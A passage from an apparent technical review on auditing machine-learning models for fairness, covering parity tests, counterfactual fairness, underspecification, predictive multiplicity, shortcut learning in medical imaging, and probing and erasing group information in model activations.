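Rates can also match because unfairness to one part of a group offsets favour to another. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
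| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares Black with white applicants, and then men with women, finds no gap. If qualifications are unrelated to race and sex, the true positive rates match too.

A company can also exploit such offsets deliberately. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) warn in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a company could select unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. They mention a milder version in hiring, where audits check that firms interview enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether these are the strongest candidates.

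### Adding features and subgroups

One improvement is to compare people who share the relevant features. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Comparing similar applicants, for example those with a steady income and short tenure, also exposes Rule 2.

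This requires the auditor to have every relevant feature. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes that such comparisons usually assume this, generally without stating it. The requirement is easier to meet for a model than for a police officer, because the developer has a list of the model's inputs. But the auditor must also decide which features are legitimate. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender avoids minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination. In the file where income equals A + X2, there is a gap between groups among people with the same financial record, but not among people with the same income.

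An auditor can check many subgroups to catch the kind of cancellation shown in the table above, but even ten yes-or-no protected attributes define 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues show that the main obstacle is computation rather than the amount of data. Finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally as hard as a standard learning problem that has no known fast solution in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often work in practice. They audited and trained classifiers on a data set about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes.

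The auditor also cannot require equal rates for every conceivable subgroup. Any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it misclassifies, so someone has to choose in advance which subgroups count. Kearns and colleagues define subgroups by protected attributes only. Rule 2 would pass such an audit if group were the only protected attribute, because income and tenure distinguish the people it treats differently.

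### Changing only the group

A lender could approve a random 30% of one group and the 30% of another group who have the largest savings. The approval rates would be equal, but the lender would be using a different rule for each group. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses this example to show the need for Themis, a program that generates random inputs, changes only a chosen attribute and counts how often the decision changes. An auditor who can submit inputs can therefore test a model without waiting for two similar people to apply.

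They also prove that, over all possible inputs, the gap between groups cannot exceed the share of inputs whose decision changes when the group changes. Each record in one group has a matching record in the other, so if every matched pair gets the same decision, the groups' rates must be equal. Equal rates do not guarantee that matched pairs get the same decision, since Rule 2 has no gap but gives many pairs different decisions.

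They tested a decision tree that predicted income from census data and was built with a method meant to prevent gender discrimination. Its rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender alone reversed the prediction for 11.27% of inputs. Changing some combination of gender, race and marital status could reverse it for 77.2%.

Matched pairs can show whether the decision depends on the group label when everything else stays fixed, which no oblivious test can do. The auditor must be able to change the label or a signal of it, such as a name, and the method does not catch a model that relies on other proxies. Random inputs may also describe people who could not exist, such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate. Restricting the test to realistic inputs avoids this but can hide differences that matter for unusual applicants.

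### When two people count as similar

Dwork and colleagues extend the comparison from identical records to similar ones. Their condition, known as individual fairness, is

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every two people x and x′

Here M(x) gives the probability of each decision for person x, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different two people are for the task. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most ten percentage points. Rule 2 fails if d is zero for applicants who differ only in group.

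The distance can also account for features that mean different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues imagine one culture that steers its most talented students into engineering and another that steers them into finance. An employer that looks for economics graduates in both groups will pick the wrong people from the first, even if it hires from both at equal rates. A well-chosen distance would count a strong engineering student from the first group as similar to a strong finance student from the second.

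The condition then depends on the distance, and Dwork and colleagues admit that obtaining it is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply it. Asking experts to judge a small sample of pairs isn't enough to guarantee the condition for everyone, according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018).

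Individual fairness ensures roughly equal rates only when the groups are similar, meaning that small changes would turn one group's mix of people into the other's. Rule 2 shows that equal rates do not ensure individual fairness.

### What would have happened in the other group

The two cases in a matched pair differ only in group, but belonging to a different group might have changed other features too. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) therefore compares a person with the same person in an imagined world where they belonged to the other group and everything that depends on group had changed accordingly. A predictor is counterfactually fair if its predictions have the same probabilities in both worlds.

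In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In simplified form, let A be 1 for this group and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, and let the preference for red cars be X = A + U. An insurer who bases premiums on X overcharges the group. Basing them on X − A, which equals U, is counterfactually fair because premiums then depend only on aggressiveness.

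A matched-pair test would reject this fair formula. A driver in the group with X = 3 is charged 3 − 1 = 2, and changing only the group label raises the charge to 3. In the counterfactual world, the driver's preference for red cars would also fall to 2, so the charge would stay at 2. X − A has the same form as the corrected score in Scenario II, where subtracting A gave different scores to people with equal incomes. Whether the subtraction removes a bias or adds one depends on what X measures and what causes it, and we can't determine either from the formula or the data.

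The auditor therefore has to supply a causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations in such a model generally cannot be falsified, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. To test ordinary predictors of law school grades on data from 21,790 students, they had to assume that their own causal model was true. Under that assumption, changing a student's race shifted the grades predicted by a model that used race and sex and, to a lesser extent, by one that ignored both. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which imagined worlds to consider.

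Kilbertus and colleagues propose conditions that do not require a counterfactual for each person. The auditor marks some features as acceptable explanations of a gap, as choice of department might be at Berkeley, and others as proxies, such as a name. Under one condition, setting the proxy to a different value must not change the distribution of scores. A name is easier to change than a person's race, but the auditor still needs to know how the proxy affects the other features. Deciding which explanations to accept is also a moral judgement. Kusner and colleagues object that a model can meet conditions on average effects while strongly favouring half the people and strongly harming the other half, because the effects again cancel.

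### Knowing every answer

An auditor who knew the model's decision for every possible input would know the decision rule. For the lender with the ambiguous file, the auditor could submit records in which income does not equal A + X2 and see which column the score follows. When there are too many inputs to try, sampling supports only a weaker claim. If 1,000 matched pairs drawn at random show no difference, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all such pairs would show one. Those pairs could all involve the same kind of applicant, as they would with Rule 3 and freelancers. For some models, a mathematical proof can cover all the inputs at once.

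We can know a model's decision rule completely and still not know how the model computes its decisions. Rules 1 and 4 return the same decision for every input, so any test that uses only inputs and decisions must give them the same result. As with the two lenders, a test cannot distinguish two systems that agree on everything it measures. Causal definitions of fairness do not change this, because they concern how people's features arise and how decisions respond to those features, not the steps inside the model.

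### What parity tests establish

Defenders of parity tests can reply that nobody designed them to reveal decision rules. Hardt and colleagues write that passing their own metric does not conclusively prove that a model is fair, nor does failing it prove unfairness. They present the metric as a way to find and measure possible problems, which people who know the field then need to investigate.

Sometimes the effect on a group is what matters. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. As Corbett-Davies and Goel recount, the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motive. Comparing rates is the right way to begin such a case, although it can't show whether the requirement was justified.

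Parity tests can also give precise results with few queries. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much better a language model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones for one group than for another. By choosing informative comments, they estimated the gap to within 0.02 after an average of 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. The estimate is solid, but it applies only to that metric and that collection of comments.

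A gap can also reveal more about a rule than equality does. If two groups have the same mix of records, a gap too large to be due to chance proves that some applicants would get a different decision in the other group. Parity can also help check a causal model. Kusner and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so a gap would show that either the predictor is counterfactually unfair or the assumptions are wrong.

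## Equal scores from different features: underspecification and shortcuts

Ordinary training could produce Rule 2 by accident. In the loan table, half of the people with only one of the two advantages repay, so approving them causes as many mistakes as rejecting them. A model that approves everyone with both advantages and rejects everyone with neither will be correct for 80 of every 100 applicants, however it treats the other two rows, and no model can do better with these features.

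That leaves four rules, which approve people with a steady income, people with long tenure, people with at least one of these, or only people with both. A model that can use a different rule for each group has 16 possible combinations, all equally accurate. Twelve of them apply different rules to the two groups, and ten of those produce different approval rates. The other two, which produce equal rates, are Rule 2 and its mirror image, which judges group A on tenure and group B on income. The repayment data don't favor a consistent rule over either of these, so chance differences in training can determine which rule the lender gets.

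### Many models with one test score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. Held-out data are examples that the developer keeps back for testing, drawn from the same source as the training data. Write R(f) for the average error of model f on data from that source, and F* for the set of models whose R(f) is close to the lowest achievable. A developer who selects models by R(f) alone could end up with any member of F*. This matters because the models in F* often behave differently on data from other sources.

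Unlike overfitting, underspecification doesn't show up in the usual test on held-out data, because the models in F* all pass it. An overfitted model does worse on that data because it has learned accidents of its training examples.

Underspecification also differs from ordinary distribution shift, in which conditions change so much that the best model for the training data is no longer a good one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the image, so the most accurate model for such data has to use the ink. Every copy of that model would have the same fault on images without ink. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models would work well under the new conditions and others would not. A developer can look for underspecification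 by retraining the model with different random seeds and checking whether the copies fail in different ways.

An epidemic model shows the problem with only two unknowns. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D the average number of days for which they are infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

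dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day whether β = 0.3 and D = 10 or β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the same equations predict that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak for the first pair of values and less than 5% for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested scores that predict a trait from genetic variants. Many variants tend to occur together, so a developer can choose one to represent each cluster, and almost any choice works equally well. The team built 1,000 such scores for the pressure inside the eye, using data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. The scores performed about equally well on other British participants, but their accuracy varied far more among participants classed as non-British. A score's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second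 (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 means perfect agreement). The variants in a cluster were interchangeable, like income and tenure, but only in the first group.

### Copies that differ only in their random seed

Nobody can list all the members of F* for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from F*. They trained the same network several times, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial weights. After checking that the copies did equally well on held-out data, they applied stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal a particular weakness. A stress test can compare subgroups, use data from new conditions, or change one detail of an input, as a matched-pair test does.

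Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina were trained with different random seeds. Their accuracy varied more on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test of 3,712 photographs. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new one. Camera type is not a protected attribute, but if the clinics that serve one group tend to use a type absent from the training data, the choice of seed affects that group more.

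Ten copies of a network for skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied more within some skin types, so an auditor would have found larger gaps between skin types in some copies than in others. Much of this variation may be noise. When D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin types among the photographs, accuracy often varied as much within the random groups as within the real ones. The exception was type IV, one of the darker types, with 798 photographs. Chance would produce a spread that large only 3% of the time, but they tested four skin types, and at least one such result would occur by chance about 11% of the time. They call the finding exploratory.

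The evidence from language is much stronger. BERT is a 2018 language model that developers adapt to particular tasks through further training, called fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, producing 100 copies for each task. On one task, scoring how similar two sentences are, the copies' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. For the stress test, each copy compared a sentence about a doctor walking with the same sentence about a woman and about a man, then did the same for other jobs. The difference between the two similarity scores shows which sex a copy associates with the job. These differences correlated with women's real share of each job at 0.7 in some copies but only 0.3 in others.

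On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the copies' accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation between their gender associations and women's share of each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, among different types of model. Copies with stronger gender associations were hardly any more accurate, so the task did not require those stronger associations.

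The last case is a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the injury from a blood test. Most patients routinely have the test in the morning, but those who need closer monitoring also have it at other times, so the timing alone helps predict risk. Fifteen versions of the network performed about equally well on held-out records. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the time stamps and removed blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without time stamps did just as well on held-out data, so the developers could probably have prevented this dependence on timing without losing accuracy.

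### Sentences that defeat word matching

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found an even wider spread. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a final layer. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to an average of 93.1% of the questions.

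McCoy and colleagues then used pairs of sentences in which the second contains only words from the first but does not follow from it. Word overlap is a useful clue in the training data, but a model that answers "yes" whenever the words overlap gets all of these pairs wrong.

| First sentence (example of the type) | Second sentence | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
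| The cook beside the guard saw the pilots. | The pilots saw the guard. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The nurses thanked the cook who the pilots saw. | The cook thanked the pilots. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The pilots saw the nurse and the cook. | The nurse saw the cook. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The nurse was thanked by the pilot. | The nurse thanked the pilot. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so most copies depended heavily on overlap and some much less. Every copy failed on passive sentences. Changing the seed made almost no difference there, so that failure is a shared defect and not a sign of underspecification.

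BERT is tiny compared with today's largest language models. Retraining one of those a hundred times would be far too expensive, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to them. Size alone may not solve the problem, though. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a large image network pretrained on 300 million images, and its copies still varied far more on some kinds of distorted image than on ordinary ones.

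Seeds matter much less on data that resemble the training data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. The copies' accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimated a standard deviation of only 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. Most of the apparent difference between seeds was chance variation on the particular test images. For 1,000 copies of a classifier trained on photographs, the estimate rose from 0.03 points on similar photographs to 0.26 on sketches. Even that is far below the standard deviation of 17 points that McCoy and colleagues found (first row of the table).

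Although Jordan's copies had almost the same error rate, they made their mistakes on different images. One test image got the right label from 36% of the copies and another from 61%. If the images had been loan applicants, changing the seed would have barely affected the lender's error rate, but many applicants would have got a different answer.

### Whose decision depends on the choice of model

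The set of almost equally accurate models is also known as the Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. If h₀ is the most accurate model of a given kind and L(h) is the error rate of model h, the set is

{h : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε}

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the developer will tolerate, such as one percentage point.

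Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in this set disagree about the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose decisions would change if the developer replaced h₀ with one other model in the set. In the loan table, both are 32% even when ε is zero, because replacing income with tenure reverses the decision for everyone who has only one of the two.

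If two models disagree on a yes-or-no decision about a person, one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2L(h₀) + ε. Models can therefore disagree most on outcomes that are hard to predict, such as reoffending.

Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for eight American data sets about defendants and prisoners, using linear models and an ε of one percentage point. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data on rearrest, the choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of the 5,380 people, and a single alternative model would have changed the predictions for 17%. In the data on violent reoffending, ambiguity was 72.9% for Black defendants and 37.2% for white defendants. The researchers also tried to break ties by fairness, looking for models with the smallest gap in accuracy between Black defendants and everyone else,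 but they still found 102 competing models.

These figures come from a search designed to find every conflicting prediction. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models to the same COMPAS data by a standard method, they found an ambiguity of only 10%. A developer who retrains a model a few times can therefore discover multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, which examines RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They trained simple scoring systems on about 10,000 past releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Their search found 78 models that were within one percentage point of the best and had small differences in error rates between groups. The weights on individual features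 varied widely, but two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time.

All 78 models made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people. The prediction for the remaining people, roughly 560, depended on the model, although most of these people had scores near the cut-off. Singh and Castillo think agreement may be high partly because they restricted the models, for example by not allowing a worse record to lower anyone's score. Their search was also not exhaustive, so there may be more disagreement than they found. The 78 models are a real example of different weights producing similar error rates.

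They suggest giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. On the test data, this reduced the false positive rate from 43% under their ordinary scoring system to 28%, but it raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Taking the lowest score still treats like cases alike, even though different people's scores come from different models, because the same rule applies to everyone and two people with the same record always get the same result.

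### When a shortcut works for one group

The ink on skin lesions and the timing of blood tests are shortcut features. They predict the label in the available data but are not what the task is about, and they can't be relied on to predict it when conditions change. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), which presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists others from earlier research, including scanner type, chest drains, rulers and the left and right markers on X-rays. Doctors use chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that responds to drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed and may miss those who still need a diagnosis.

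A model can satisfy a parity test because of a shortcut. Suppose a hospital X-rays some patients in bed with a portable machine, which takes blurrier pictures and prints a marker on each one. A model reports pneumonia if it detects either a shadow on the lung or the marker. Bedside X-rays are more common in group A. Among 100 pneumonia patients in that group, the model finds 20 by the shadow and 60 by the marker alone. Among 100 in group B, it finds 70 by the shadow and 10 by the marker alone. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups, and if the false positive rates are also equal, the model satisfies equalized odds. If the hospital then replaces its portable machines with ones that print no marker, the true positive rate drops to 20% in group A and 70% in group B.

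Unlike Rule 2, this model applies one rule to everyone, so a matched-pair test would not reveal a problem. The groups still differ in how many of their correct diagnoses depend on something that could disappear.

### Retraining to find a shortcut

A shortcut is only one possible cause of different error rates between groups. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test for shortcuts in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They took a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and gave it a second output, which predicts the patient's age from the same internal features. They could then train the network to carry more or less information about age in those features. They trained 125 models, using five seeds for each of 25 settings, and measured how much age information each model contained with a probe. If models with more age information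 also have larger differences in error rates by age, they conclude that a shortcut contributes to the unfairness.

They tried the method on three versions of the training data. In the original, patients with fluid were on average about three years older than those without, and models with more age information were slightly less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.22. When they removed records to widen the age difference to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they matched the ages, no significant correlation remained.

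They also applied the test to a model that identifies enlarged hearts in X-rays, this time looking at race, which networks can often detect in such images. Among 3,818 patients, retrained versions of the model that encoded more information about race tended to have larger gaps in error rates between Black and white patients, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the retrained models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

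In a model for skin conditions, by contrast, varying the age information had no statistically significant effect on fairness. The network contained a lot of information about age, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and performance on acne differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Brown and colleagues suggest that performance may differ because acne looks different in older patients, or because the labels or images are of uneven quality. The evidence against a shortcut is not strong, however, because the correlation between age information and fairness was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the X-ray data.

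Few outside auditors could run this test, since it requires the training data and enough computing power to train more than a hundred models. It also assesses the training procedure, not the particular model a hospital uses. Because it measures changes in the gap between groups, it might miss a shortcut like the portable machine's marker, which causes no gap until the machines change.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

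Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied what happens when a model is used somewhere other than where it was trained. They trained 3,456 networks on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, using four diagnostic tasks and six training methods, some of which try to remove the influence of age, race, sex, or race and sex combined. They measured fairness by comparing how often the networks made the more dangerous error in each group, either missing a disease or declaring an ill patient healthy.

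With ordinary training, the gaps between age groups were as large as 30%. The corrective methods worked well on the Boston data. For enlarged hearts, some closed a 20-percentage-point gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, with little loss of overall accuracy. But for recognising healthy patients, the models with smaller gaps in errors tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

These improvements did not reliably carry over to five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Yang and colleagues checked 16 combinations of task and protected attribute. In one, the models that were fairer in Boston were almost always fairer elsewhere too, with a correlation of 0.98. In five, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

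The study also followed a model in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly declared women and men healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A parity test at Stanford would have given an accurate result for that hospital, but the Boston hospital would have been wrong to rely on it.

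The researchers then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose among the models. They compared several criteria across 42 combinations of outside data set, task and attribute. On average, choosing the model whose internal features revealed the least about the protected attribute, as measured by a probe, led to smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The probe therefore predicted fairness on outside data better than the parity test did. This is an average over X-ray models, and it does not show that the selected models ignored the attribute. The method would also be a bad choice where the attribute is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

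Brown and colleagues found that the amount of age information in a model was a poor guide to its fairness. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in models trained on the age-matched data and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data, although both sets of models contained roughly equal amounts of age information. The two studies are compatible because Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, so the information had the same opportunity to become a shortcut in each model.

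Across radiology, models can perform worse when moved to a new hospital. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) found that specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24% at outside sites, although most models still detected more than 85% of disease cases. Shortcuts are only one possible reason, since hospitals also differ in their patients, scanners and procedures.

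### Stress tests are outcome tests too

Someone could take these results as evidence that auditors only need better outcome tests and don't need to look inside models. A stress test compares inputs with outputs. Nobody had to examine BERT's weights to discover that some copies match words, and a hospital can try a model on its own X-rays without knowing anything about the network.

The objection is correct about most of the evidence, since only the two X-ray studies relied on probes. But a stress test finds only the kind of weakness it was designed to find, so it matters who could have designed each one. Anyone planning to use the retinal network in new clinics might have thought to test it on a new type of camera, provided they could get photographs from one. Skin type and job stereotypes were already public controversies. Other tests drew on specialist knowledge. The kidney test required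 someone who knew that hospitals take routine blood samples in the morning, and being able to read an X-ray helps in noticing a chest drain. The test sentences came from researchers who had worked out which grammatical shortcuts would succeed on the training data.

Passing one stress test is also little guarantee of passing another. When D'Amour and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT on a dozen language tests, the scores on most pairs of tests were only weakly correlated.

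When a model uses a table of features, an auditor can rely partly on a routine search instead of insight. A program could take every pair of features that usually agree, such as declared income and payroll deposits, and test the model on records in which they differ. This would uncover Rule 3 without anyone having to think of freelancers. Images and text don't come with a list of features to separate, so the data has no column for chest drains.

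D'Amour and colleagues also describe a theoretical case in which even an expert on the subject could not guess the right test. A simple network computes

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

where W is a table of random weights that stays fixed, σ is the function that each unit applies to its sum, and training sets only the weights θ. Two networks with different random tables have the same error on ordinary data. Yet for each network there is a small shift in the inputs that roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. The direction of the shift depends on W, so an auditor would need either the weights or a large number of queries to find it. Real inputs may never shift in such an unlucky direction, but the example shows that equally accurate models can have weaknesses unrelated to anything people know about the task.

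Looking inside a model may not show how much a difference in computation matters. The 78 models in the Catalan study had very different weights, yet their predictions agreed for most people, so such a difference may affect few decisions. An auditor who found that part of the pneumonia network responds to the portable machine's marker would still have to run the network on X-rays with and without the marker to learn how many diagnoses depend on it. That is an outcome test, but having looked inside the network, the auditor would have known to run it before the hospital replaced its machines.

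## Group membership inside the model: encoded or used

In the X-ray studies, a probe that read age or race from a network's internal features was sometimes a good guide to unfairness and sometimes a poor one. Part of the confusion is that "the model knows the patient's race" can mean three things:

- Encoded: someone who has the model's activations can work out a person's group from them.
- Used: the model's output would change if the encoded group changed.
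- Wrongly used: the resulting change in output breaks a legal or moral standard.

A model can use group membership only if its activations encode it, but encoding it doesn't mean the model uses it. For example, a probe can often guess tenure from the single unit that computes Rule 1, even though Rule 1 ignores tenure. Using group membership also isn't always wrong. The clinic that scans men for chest pain and women for fatigue has a good reason to take patients' sex into account.

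### How to train a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a loan network encodes sex. The auditor runs 10,000 applicants through the network, records one layer's activations for each, and notes each applicant's sex. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. On 8,000 of the records, the auditor fits

P(woman | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Training chooses the w and b that make the recorded answers most probable. The auditor then measures accuracy on the other 2,000 applicants and compares it with the score from always giving the most common answer. This is a linear probe, because it only adds up weighted activations. A nonlinear probe puts a small neural network in place of the sum.

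High accuracy on the 2,000 applicants shows that the layer encodes sex, at least in combination with what the probe has learned. It does not show that the network uses this information, because the auditor trained the probe to predict sex, while the lender trained the network to predict repayment. If the network's output is v · h, where h is the layer's activations and v is the network's own weights, then moving the activations a distance c along the probe's direction w changes the output by c × (v · w). When v and w are at right angles, this change is zero, so the loan decision would stay the same however accurate the probe was.

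### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by doing the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. Nothing about grammar helps with this task. A probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

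selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. This second probe could learn almost any labelling of words, so its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Accuracy and selectivity can also lead to different conclusions. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were more selective on the second.

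Each applicant appears only once in a lender's data, so a probe can't score well on the test set by memorising applicants. But postcodes recur, as words do in text, and the probe could memorise those. To check for this, an auditor could give each postcode a random label and see whether the probe learns the labels. If it does, a high score for race may only mean that the activations encode the postcode and that the probe has learned which postcodes are mostly Black.

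*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks. The method it tested scored 74% on random tags, making it the least selective probe by this measure, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain anything that helps predict random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which accounts for both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

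Sometimes control probes leave little doubt that a model encodes a property. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing, while the real probes were right almost 100% of the time on two of the three tasks. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity, meaning a large gap between real and control accuracy, as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't show that the model uses the property.

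### Erasing a property to see what breaks

A researcher can test whether a model uses a property by removing it and checking whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, removed the direction the probe had found, and repeated this with new probes until none was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

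Any large edit may damage a model, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The figures below are percentages and cover words left unmasked in BERT's input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction, unedited | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
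| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries in BERT, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removal harmed word prediction, though six is a small sample. The result for grammatical relations, in the first row, is hard to interpret because removing them meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

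As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the last step. Accuracy returned to 93% or more for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so erasing that property had also removed other information. They also repeated the test with the words hidden, as they are when BERT is trained. In this version, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, a little more than removing random directions did. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the task. Also, editing the last layer can't show whether the model uses the property in an earlier one.

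### What a perfect linear erasure leaves behind

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated deletions with a single formula. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activations. Part of the proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activations. Under the usual (convex) measures of error, giving everyone in the group that average output cannot increase the probe's error. If all groups have the same average activations, everyone gets the same output, so the probe can do no better than a constant guess. The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with group, and undoes the rescaling. No other linear edit that equalizes the group averages changes the activations less, on average.

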